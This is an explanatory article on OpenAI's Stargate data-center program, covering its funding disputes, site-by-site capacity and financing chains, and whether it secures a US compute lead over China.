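# The Stargate Project: disputes over its funding, its place in an AGI race with China, and its costs

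## What was announced in January 2025, and what has been built?

The Stargate Project is a program to build data centers in the United States for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its backers put the cost at $500 billion. OpenAI announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, with three partners: SoftBank, a Japanese investment group; Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company; and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The four said that a new company, the Stargate joint venture, would own and finance the program. OpenAI has since used the name for most of the computing capacity that other firms build for it. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, immediately responded that the partners did not have the money. People still disagree about the funding, whether the United States needs Stargate to stay ahead of China, who controls the machines, and who pays to power them.

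### Data centers, gigawatts and compute

An AI data center is one or more warehouse-like buildings full of chips made for AI. Companies use the chips to train models and run them for customers. The largest sites draw as much electricity as a small city, according to *AI data centers*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. Builders state a site's size in units of power because electricity limits how many chips it can hold, and because the power supply stays roughly fixed as newer chips replace older ones. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). New York City needs about 11 GW at its yearly peak.

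Power figures for the same site can differ because some count only IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, while others count total facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and everything else. At Stargate's sites, total facility power is roughly 25 to 45 percent higher than IT power.

Compute means the computing power of the chips. Since sites use different chips, Epoch AI converts their compute into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. The conversion compares the maximum number of 8-bit operations each chip can do per second. A building with 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips has about 127,000 H100-equivalents of compute.

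The partners said this compute would help bring about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

### The White House announcement

Donald Trump presented the program in the Roosevelt Room the day after his inauguration, alongside OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, SoftBank head Masayoshi Son, and Oracle founder and executive chairman Larry Ellison. *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* (Gerut, 2025) reported that Son promised an initial $100 billion and gave $500 billion over four years as a goal. OpenAI's written statement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), was slightly firmer, saying that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would start deploying $100 billion "immediately". It also said that the partners were still finalizing their agreements.

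Fortune (2025) described a plan in which private money would fund at least the first $100 billion. For his part, Trump promised executive orders to make sure that the data centers would have enough energy. He also said that the investment would probably create 100,000 jobs. OpenAI said in its statement that it would create "hundreds of thousands", without separating construction jobs from permanent ones.

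SoftBank took financial responsibility for the joint venture and OpenAI took operational responsibility, with Son as chairman. All four partners were to put in equity. The statement also listed five "key initial technology partners": Oracle and OpenAI again, the chip designers Arm and Nvidia, and Microsoft. Microsoft was not listed as a funder, and its role as one of several technology partners marked a change, because it had until then been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. On the same day, Microsoft announced that the exclusive deal was ending but that it would keep a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer it new hosting work first, and could go elsewhere if Microsoft was unable to do it.

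### Where the plan came from

The name Stargate first belonged to a Microsoft plan. In March 2024, the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were working on a data center project that might cost $100 billion. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024), the project was to include a supercomputer named Stargate, due to start up in 2028.

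OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was giving it. In mid-2024 the two companies made a deal with Oracle that let OpenAI's work run on Microsoft's cloud platform in Oracle's data centers. The Information reported that by the end of the year Altman still could not get enough servers from Microsoft to stay ahead of competitors. The New York Times, as quoted by the technology writer Siegler, described OpenAI's executives as struggling in this period to find the $100 billion they needed for Stargate.

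GZERO Media noted news reports that the deal had been in the works for months before Trump won the election. Altman was meanwhile courting the people around Trump. A few days before the inauguration, he spoke with the president-elect by phone for 25 minutes to prepare the announcement, according to a Times account carried by The Japan Times (2025). Fortune (2025) found it "not entirely clear" what the new administration did to put the venture together.

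Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, also began before the announcement. It started in the second quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to the end of May, almost eight months before the White House event. OpenAI's statement said that building was under way in Texas, and Ellison told the audience that ten data centers of half a million square feet each were already under construction there. Abilene is the only site now running. The rest of the program came after the announcement, and no other site on Epoch AI's list saw construction before the third quarter of 2025.

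The plan grew in the meantime. OpenAI's January statement gave no figure in gigawatts, but by July 2025 the companies were working toward a commitment of 10 GW. An agreement with Oracle that month added 4.5 GW and took the total past 5 GW, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape*. In September the partners announced five more sites, three of them with Oracle. One of those three, somewhere in the Midwest, did not yet have a public location, according to E&E News' *Trump-backed ‘Stargate’ project unveils plans for 5 AI sites*.

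### The seven sites

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the fullest public survey of the program, describes seven US sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. The table shows the sites as described in the April 23, 2026 version, with capacity given as total facility power.

| Site | Developer | Owner of the chips | Planned capacity | Power source | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
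| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (a SoftBank company) | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Mostly new plant and storage from SB Energy | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Grid, 70% from solar, wind and batteries | Late 2028 |
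| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Grid | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Probably grid | Unknown |

OpenAI is the user at all seven sites. The Stargate joint venture is not in the table, either as a developer or as an owner of chips. Lordstown differs from the other sites because it is mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment.

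The capacities add up to a little over 9 GW, just under New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI estimates that this will power about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much AI compute as existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Its figures for the individual sites add up to closer to 18 million, so the 20 million seems to be generously rounded. The comparison conveys the scale but is a poor guide to OpenAI's future share, because the world will have many more chips by the time the sites are finished.

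Several of the completion dates are Epoch AI's cautious guesses rather than company deadlines. For Milam County, Epoch AI noted that comparable sites have taken 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to a full gigawatt. That pointed to the start of 2028, but it chose the end of that year because delays are more likely than speedups. It added a year to the date in a New Mexico permit for similar reasons. If the dates hold, six of the seven sites will be complete just within the four years the partners set in January 2025.

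### Abilene, and progress elsewhere

On April 23, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had 0.3 GW of facility power in operation, down from 0.6 GW in the April 17 version of its survey. It had judged that four of the eight buildings were operating, but Oracle posted on April 22 that 200 MW of IT power was operational, which matches two buildings. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from above in March, but a building can have a finished shell and chillers in place before its chips are working.

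Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, lists buildings 3 and 4 as starting up around late May. On September 10, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, or 75 percent of the total. On November 1, Epoch AI raised its figure to 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents, which would mean the whole campus is running.

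Epoch AI inferred that last step. Building 8 looked in March 2026 much as building 3 had looked the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed that it would also start operating seven months later. The entry is slightly inconsistent, because elsewhere it lists building 3 as starting up after eight months, and on that schedule building 8 would have been ready in late November. Either way, 618 MW is confirmed and the remaining 206 MW is a reasonable estimate.

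Epoch AI now ranks Abilene as the third-largest known AI data center in the world by IT power, behind Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 MW) and Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle (1,037 MW). OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but chose other locations instead, and Microsoft took the adjoining 900 MW. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the finished campus at $31.2 billion, under a third of the $100 billion that the partners planned to deploy "immediately", though this excludes money already spent on construction at the other sites.

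None of those other sites had any computing power online when Epoch AI last reported on them, in the spring and summer of 2026. Almost two years into the four-year schedule, about an eighth of the seven-site plan is therefore running, counting the last two buildings at Abilene.

Shackelford County shows most clearly how long the remaining sites will take. Vantage had promised to hand over the first of ten buildings there in late 2026, but state filings now say its construction will end in February 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* allows six more months for installation, so the first 140 MW would come online in August 2027 and the last of the capacity in November 2028. In Michigan, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reported a groundbreaking in June 2026 and said around 700 union tradespeople would work on the 250-acre campus. Satellite images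 had shown land clearing there since December. Some neighbors still oppose the project.

The New Mexico site is the largest of the seven and has the most visible trouble. Its developer has changed the power plan from gas plants to as much as 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which make electricity from fuel without burning it. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which warns that events outside a company's control may keep it from meeting a contract. Oracle cited possible delays in securing power, according to Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Reuters' source said Oracle cannot leave the lease, and Oracle insisted that the site was still on schedule for 2028.

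### The Ohio campus

The largest addition came after Epoch AI's survey. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had secured about 8 GW of IT power at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, with Nvidia guaranteeing part of the financing, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. The survey's 9 GW total for the seven earlier sites is equivalent to roughly 7 GW of IT power, so this campus would be larger than all of them combined.

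It is also much further off. The first 800 MW should be available in 2028, largely over existing power lines, and construction will run until 2032. Later phases need new power plants and transmission lines, and OpenAI says the project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. The company expects 35,000 construction jobs over the six years and 2,500 permanent ones.

Sources differ on whether PORTS-Pike is part of Stargate. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that SB Energy was planning the campus before OpenAI committed to it, and that in March 2026 no user had publicly committed to the whole site. OpenAI's announcement does not use the word Stargate, but Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* counts the campus among the US Stargate projects. It is also unclear whether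 Stargate includes Project Camellia in Effingham County, Georgia, for which OpenAI is contracting 3.2 GW of power between 2028 and 2032. With both included, OpenAI's US plans go well past the 10 GW announced in 2025, but most of the extra capacity would arrive after the project's four-year period ends.

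## Did the partners have the money that Musk said was missing?

Within hours of the White House event, Musk wrote on X, the social network he owns, "They don't actually have the money." He then added, "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority." According to Fortune's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project* (2025), Altman replied "Wrong, as you surely know" and invited Musk to visit the first site, where work had already begun. He also wrote that what is great for the country "isn't always what's optimal for your companies", and hoped that Musk would mostly put the country first in his new government role. In another post, Altman called Musk the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time.

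Musk and Altman both had something to gain. Musk had helped found OpenAI, left in 2018, and now ran a competitor, xAI. He was also suing OpenAI over its move to become a for-profit company, as Data Center Dynamics noted. He was disputing the president's flagship announcement while holding a White House job. Altman needed lenders and suppliers to believe in the project because OpenAI was losing money and could not pay for it alone.

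The next day, CNBC asked Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella about Musk's claim. Nadella answered, "I'm good for my $80 billion" (Pringle, 2025, *Satya Nadella says he's 'good for $80 billion'*). Musk agreed that Nadella "definitely does have the money". But the $80 billion was Microsoft's investment budget for the year, meant for its Azure cloud service, and Nadella said he did not know the details of what the Stargate partners were investing, so his answer is not evidence either way about Stargate's funding.

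### Cash, pledges and borrowing

Musk and Altman were arguing about how much cash the partners held, how much they had promised to put in, and how much they could borrow.

The partners did not have the cash. Data Center Knowledge's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025) put SoftBank's cash at $25 billion at the end of September 2024, and Fortune cited an estimate of $30 billion. Oracle had about $11 billion in cash and securities. The two companies therefore had at most about $40 billion between them, and both had other uses for it.

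Musk's figure of $10 billion is harder to check because it depends on what he meant by "secured". SoftBank had much more than that in the bank, but it may not have set any of it aside for Stargate. SoftBank declined to comment at the time.

The best account of the pledges comes from The Information, which reported what Altman had told colleagues. OpenAI and SoftBank each planned to put in $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX about $7 billion each:

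$19 + 19 + 7 + 7 = 52$ billion dollars

The partners' $52 billion was about half of the first $100 billion and 10.4 percent of the full $500 billion. Outside investors and lenders were to supply the remaining $48 billion for the first stage, or $448 billion for the whole program. The $448 billion is about $8.60 for every dollar from the partners.

Even the $52 billion was less certain than it appears. OpenAI was losing money, so its $19 billion would have to come largely from investors, including SoftBank, which had bought $500 million of OpenAI's stock in October 2024 and wanted to buy up to $1.5 billion more. Money that SoftBank pays for OpenAI shares, or borrows to buy them, is not an investment in Stargate, because OpenAI can spend it on salaries or anything else. If OpenAI does use it for Stargate, adding it to OpenAI's pledge would count the same dollars twice.

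The reported pledges also do not match the reported ownership shares. OpenAI and SoftBank were to own 40 percent each, which would leave 20 percent for Oracle and MGX, who were to supply 27 percent of the partners' money. Either the figures were rough or the partners had not agreed on equal terms.

Borrowing was a more realistic source of money than Musk's posts implied. SoftBank owned about 90 percent of the chip designer Arm, a stake worth roughly $144 billion at the time. Data Center Knowledge said that SoftBank might also use project financing, in which lenders rely on the income from a particular project, to turn tens of billions into hundreds of billions of dollars. But investors might then demand higher interest on SoftBank's own bonds.

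Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, concluded two days after the announcement that both men were right "to some extent". SoftBank had nowhere near the money required, but the data center in Texas was under construction anyway. They considered only the first phase certain, and it covered just part of the $100 billion.

### The joint venture that did not start

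The Stargate joint venture was supposed to use these pledges to build data centers, but it never started operating. Early in 2025, Oracle had not signed any Stargate contract, though Ellison expected a large one "fairly soon", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle yet to sign Stargate contract*. In June, Oracle chief executive Safra Catz told analysts that Stargate "is still in formation", CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings* reported. She added that Oracle's business with OpenAI was very much part of its future, according to Asianet Newsable. So Oracle was already treating its direct dealings with OpenAI as separate from the joint venture.

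In July, The Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had not completed a single data center deal in six months and had cut its near-term goal to one small facility in Ohio. When a user on X brought up Musk's old post about the money, Musk replied, "They simply don't", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Doubles Down On OpenAI-Softbank Stargate Doubts*. The Journal's report supported him less than it seemed to, because it attributed the slow progress to disagreements between OpenAI and SoftBank over structure and control. SoftBank's chief financial officer gave a similar explanation in August, blaming long negotiations and decisions about locations.

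By September, OpenAI executives said that Stargate now covered almost everything the company did with chips and data centers, including projects that had started months before the announcement but not Microsoft's data centers, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI ramps up 500bn Stargate AI buildout despite investor concerns* (2025). This change makes it hard to test the $500 billion promise, since spending can count toward the total even if the joint venture had nothing to do with it.

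In February 2026, The Information gave the fullest account of what had gone wrong. According to The Decoder's summary, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, the joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centers more than a year after its announcement. The partners had argued about who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build data centers by itself, but lenders refused to finance billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each.

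The strongest evidence for Musk's side is that a lack of money stopped OpenAI from owning the data centers. Ownership would have made it less dependent on cloud companies and might have been cheaper in the long run.

OpenAI and SoftBank split control of the site in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI had hoped to build it alone, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. OpenAI's team made several trips to Japan in September and October 2025 to negotiate with Son, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers so it took control of hardware*. The companies announced a compromise in January 2026. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy owns and builds the site, while OpenAI controls the design and signs a long lease. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy.

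Because of the delays, OpenAI missed its goal of securing 10 GW through Oracle and SoftBank by the end of 2025, and made deals with Amazon, Google and the chipmakers AMD and Cerebras to get more compute.

In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped their plan to expand the Abilene campus. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* gave the reported reasons as trouble with financing, delays in getting power, and changes in OpenAI's demand forecasts. OpenAI may also have wanted newer chips at other sites, and a winter outage lasting several days had hurt its relations with Crusoe, the developer. The Information (2026) reported that OpenAI had turned down the expansion several weeks earlier. It's hard to say how much the financing trouble contributed to the decision. Microsoft later took the adjoining capacity, so the location was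 still good enough for a company with plenty of cash.

The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI had "abandoned the joint venture in favour of a series of large bilateral deals", as quoted in Newsquawk's *OpenAI's USD 500bln "Stargate" plan to secure computing power is being reworked*. OpenAI now preferred to lease capacity long-term and called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI executives said the aim was still to build more compute.

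### How the sites get their money

The sites that OpenAI uses depend on a chain of contracts, in which each company borrows on the strength of the next one's promise to pay. At a typical Oracle site, it works like this:

1. A developer such as Crusoe or Vantage finds land and power and borrows money to put up the buildings.
2. Oracle signs a long lease. Lenders are willing to finance the developer because they expect Oracle to pay the rent.
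3. Oracle buys the chips and installs them, using its own cash, new shares, bonds and credit from suppliers.
4. OpenAI pays Oracle to use the finished computers. It hopes to cover this from sales and from money that it raises from investors.

Chips are the most expensive part of a data center. Cyprus Mail reported that land, buildings and standard equipment make up about $15 billion of the cost of a $50 billion data center. Chips are also harder to finance than buildings because nobody knows how long they will stay useful. OpenAI estimated that leasing chips instead of buying them could save 10 to 15 percent.

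In September 2025, OpenAI hoped that an investment of up to $100 billion from Nvidia, starting with $10 billion in cash, would help. Five months later, The Decoder reported that the deal would not go ahead as the companies had first described it.

The chain lets OpenAI use data centers that it could not buy, but it moves a lot of risk onto Oracle. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent to the developers and interest to its bondholders. OpenAI and Oracle share the construction risk, so both pay if the work runs late or over budget and both gain if it costs less than planned.

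OpenAI has promised to buy $300 billion of compute from Oracle over five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*. That is more than 25 times the cash and securities Oracle held in January 2025, so Oracle has had to raise a great deal of money to buy the equipment. On November 20, 2026, after selling $20 billion of shares and bonds, Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It also said that any media reports to the contrary were wrong, but didn't say which reports it meant (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

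Part of this funding is vendor financing, in which suppliers lend to their customer or let it pay later. Oracle said this financing was in place and did not depend on further talks with suppliers. It also said it expected to take in more cash than it spends on operations and investment (positive free cash flow) only in the half-year starting in December 2027, the second half of its 2028 fiscal year. If Oracle is right, it now has the money for its part of the program, almost two years after the White House event, but OpenAI may still be unable to pay Oracle.

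### The Ohio lease

The PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio needed a different arrangement because OpenAI is leasing it from SB Energy, with no company like Oracle in between. OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, so SB Energy has to find money years before it receives much rent.

Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reported that SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for the campus. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) put the whole project above $500 billion, which was the planned cost of all of Stargate. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reported that Nvidia expects each gigawatt to require $50 billion to $60 billion in total spending. At that rate, 8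 GW would require $400 billion to $480 billion, so the Straits Times figure is plausible.

Lenders would hesitate to rely on OpenAI's promise to pay rent for 20 years, so Nvidia agreed to provide a backstop, which is a promise to cover losses if OpenAI does not pay. The backstop covers the first 4.25 GW, and Nvidia's payments are capped at $105 billion. It supports the land, power and buildings, but not the chips. Nvidia also has an option to take on the remaining 3.75 GW (NVIDIA, 2026).

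The guarantee takes effect if OpenAI misses its lease payments or becomes insolvent and defaults. The owner then tries to find another tenant or sell the property, and Nvidia covers any shortfall between the proceeds and a minimum value fixed in advance. For example, if the minimum for one part of the campus were $10 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $6 billion, Nvidia would pay $4 billion. The actual minimum values are not public, so it is hard to estimate how much Nvidia might lose.

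OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays under the guarantee, as Data Center Frontier explained. That promise would offer little protection if OpenAI became insolvent, because OpenAI would then lack the money to pay. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) pointed out that the guarantee ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia's credit is in effect substituting for OpenAI's until then.

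Critics call this circular financing, since Nvidia is taking on risk to help a customer buy its chips. Nvidia would be the only chip supplier, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the site could bring in up to $200 billion in revenue, according to Rooprai and Bautzer in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. Huang denied that the deal was circular, saying that OpenAI will pay the rent. He also argued that many other companies could use the site if OpenAI left.

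Huang's second argument is reasonable for a single failed tenant in a strong market, but weaker if OpenAI goes bankrupt, which is when Nvidia would have to pay. Demand for AI data centers would probably have fallen by then, and Nvidia would need a new tenant for several gigawatts in rural Ohio. Investors seem to have had similar worries. Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5 percent during the day in July when investors learned that it was considering a $250 billion guarantee, and the final figure was less than half of that.

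The backstop does not complete the financing. When the companies signed the deal in August 2026, they had not decided how to split the money between equity and debt. Rooprai and Bautzer's sources expected some of the equity to come from SoftBank and a possible stock market listing of SB Energy, with loans and perhaps bonds to follow. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

### Can OpenAI pay its share?

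At a Wall Street Journal conference in November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop", saying that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow money for AI chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Friar soon took back the word "backstop", and Altman wrote on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He said that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He acknowledged talks about federal loan guarantees for chip factories, but considered that a separate issue.

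The Ohio deal is consistent with what Altman said, because the guarantee comes from Nvidia. The federal government is helping in other ways, such as making some of the land available.

In the same post, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. OpenAI has since changed some of its plans, so the total may have changed. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had changed little over the previous two months. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter.

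These averages overstate the immediate problem if OpenAI's bills grow as new sites open, as its rent in Ohio will. Investors have been willing to cover its losses so far, and State of AI cited a valuation of about $852 billion. But OpenAI cannot meet its commitments from its present income, so it needs sales to keep growing quickly, or investors to keep funding it, for years after the buildings are finished.

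### Whose claims held up?

Musk's first statement was right if he meant that the partners did not have $100 billion or $500 billion in cash, but wrong if he meant that Stargate could not go ahead without it. Developers, Oracle and lenders have paid for a campus at Abilene that is now mostly or fully running. His claim about SoftBank's $10 billion remains unproven. When he repeated the charge in July 2025, he was right that the joint venture was failing, but that month OpenAI and Oracle agreed to add 4.5 GW of capacity outside the venture.

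Altman told the truth about the construction site, but work there had begun long before the joint venture existed, so the site was not evidence that the new company had any money. His reply of "wrong" to Musk was misleading about the funding, and the partners' promise to start deploying $100 billion "immediately" through the new company was false in practice. Altman's broader confidence that someone would finance the data centers has proved much more justified, though mostly because other companies agreed to take risks that lenders would not take on OpenAI alone.

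## Does Stargate secure a US lead over China?

When OpenAI announced Stargate, it wrote that the data centers would "secure American leadership in AI" and provide "a strategic capability" to protect the national security of America and its allies. It did not name China or explain what the strategic capability would be. Trump was more direct, saying in his *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025) that "China is a competitor, and others are competitors" and that he wanted to keep the technology in the United States. Altman thanked him for making it possible "for AGI to get built here". Son predicted that AGI would come "very, very soon", followed by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

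The idea that the United States and China are in an AI race that one of them must win is older than Stargate. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

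OpenAI put China at the center of its lobbying after the announcement. In comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, it said it hoped that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" would prevail over authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* described an "Electron Gap" between the US and China.

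On October 27, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), made that argument to the White House science office. He wrote that China had added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW, about an eighth as much. He asked for a national target of adding 100 GW a year, ten times the planned size of Stargate. He also proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors would help pay for secure data centers for defense and intelligence work. This proposal was much more specific than anything OpenAI had written about national security in January.

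OpenAI has not set out its case as a formal argument, but it seems to need four premises:

1. More compute brings AGI sooner.
2. The US lead depends on adding compute at home.
3. Stargate adds compute that would not otherwise exist.
4. A US lead makes the outcome safer or freer.

### Does more compute bring AGI sooner?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that for at least a decade, developers have steadily improved AI by using more data and computing power. Whether this will lead to AGI is less certain. Transformer cites two prominent Chinese scientists, Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, who think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world.

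Stargate's compute will not all go to research either. OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users when Lehane wrote his letter, most of them using its products for free, and chips answering their questions cannot train a new model at the same time.

The best-known counterexample is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025, the day before the White House event. R1 reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and programming tests, and anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, partly because investors wondered whether AI companies needed so many chips.

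DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. The company's technical report on V3 says the main training took 2.8 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices. The training ran on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, made to comply with US export rules. Abilene, with about 500 times as much compute, could in principle do the same amount of calculation in under three hours.

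R1 showed that a company with far less hardware than OpenAI could come close to OpenAI's best public model within months, so a large lead in compute does not necessarily produce a large lead in models. But R1 did not show that compute had stopped mattering. The $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek was following an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work. Companies with many more chips can also use DeepSeek's methods. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

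More compute probably helps, but Stargate's timetable fits badly with its backers' predictions. If AGI comes as soon as Son expects, most of the sites will open too late to contribute much. If it takes until the 2030s, China will have time to build up its own chip industry.

### China has the power but not the chips

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity by 2030, or 300 GW a year. Two-thirds of that is supposed to be renewable, so it will produce less electricity than the same capacity in gas or nuclear plants, but the gap between the countries is still very large.

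But national totals are a poor measure of what limits American data centers. If all seven Stargate sites ran at full power all year, they would use about 79 billion kilowatt-hours, less than 2 percent of US generation. The harder problem is getting enough electricity to each site by the time the chips arrive. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. The United States also imports many of its transformers, some from China. Lehane's requests for faster permits and more transmission lines address this problem better than his comparison of 429 GW with 51 GW.

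China's main problem is chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied Horinger, one of the country's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much power the buildings could use from satellite images of the cooling equipment, and worked out which chips were probably inside from Huawei's sales. They concluded that Horinger has about 7 percent as much compute as Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, which belongs to Musk's SpaceX and is not part of Stargate.

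| | Huawei Horinger | Stargate Abilene | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 824 MW | 1,246 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1.02 million | About 1.1 million |
| H100-equivalents per MW | About 480 | About 1,240 | About 900 |

Horinger has 21 percent of Abilene's power but 8 percent of its compute, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. China can partly make up for this with its extra electricity. The estimate of 81,000 for Horinger has a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is less than a seventh of Abilene's compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

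China does not seem to have so many more sites than the United States that comparing single sites would be misleading. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of Chinese data centers of all kinds at just over 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States. The gap is wider for AI data centers. *China's Data Center Boom* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that the United States has about ten times as many, although China is building quickly and faces little public opposition.

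The difference in chip production is even larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand in China.

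One of Huawei's main bottlenecks is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI explained that Chinese chips also have less reliable software, so Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

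The US lead in compute depends on export policy as well as on construction. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under some conditions. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same processing speed, so three million of them would have roughly three times the computing power of Stargate's Abilene site. A decision on export licenses could therefore affect the balance more than several Stargate sites would.

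### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the figures for chips suggest. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* put DeepSeek V4 three to six months behind its American equivalent in April 2026. This is a rough estimate, but it agrees with *The Great AI Game*, a 2026 paper from an Austrian research institute, which found that open models consistently close the gap to the leading ones within months. Everlyn and colleagues even place China "at the frontier of the global model race", citing the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Chinese technology leaders have been more cautious. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that several of them played down the chance of overtaking the United States in January 2026.

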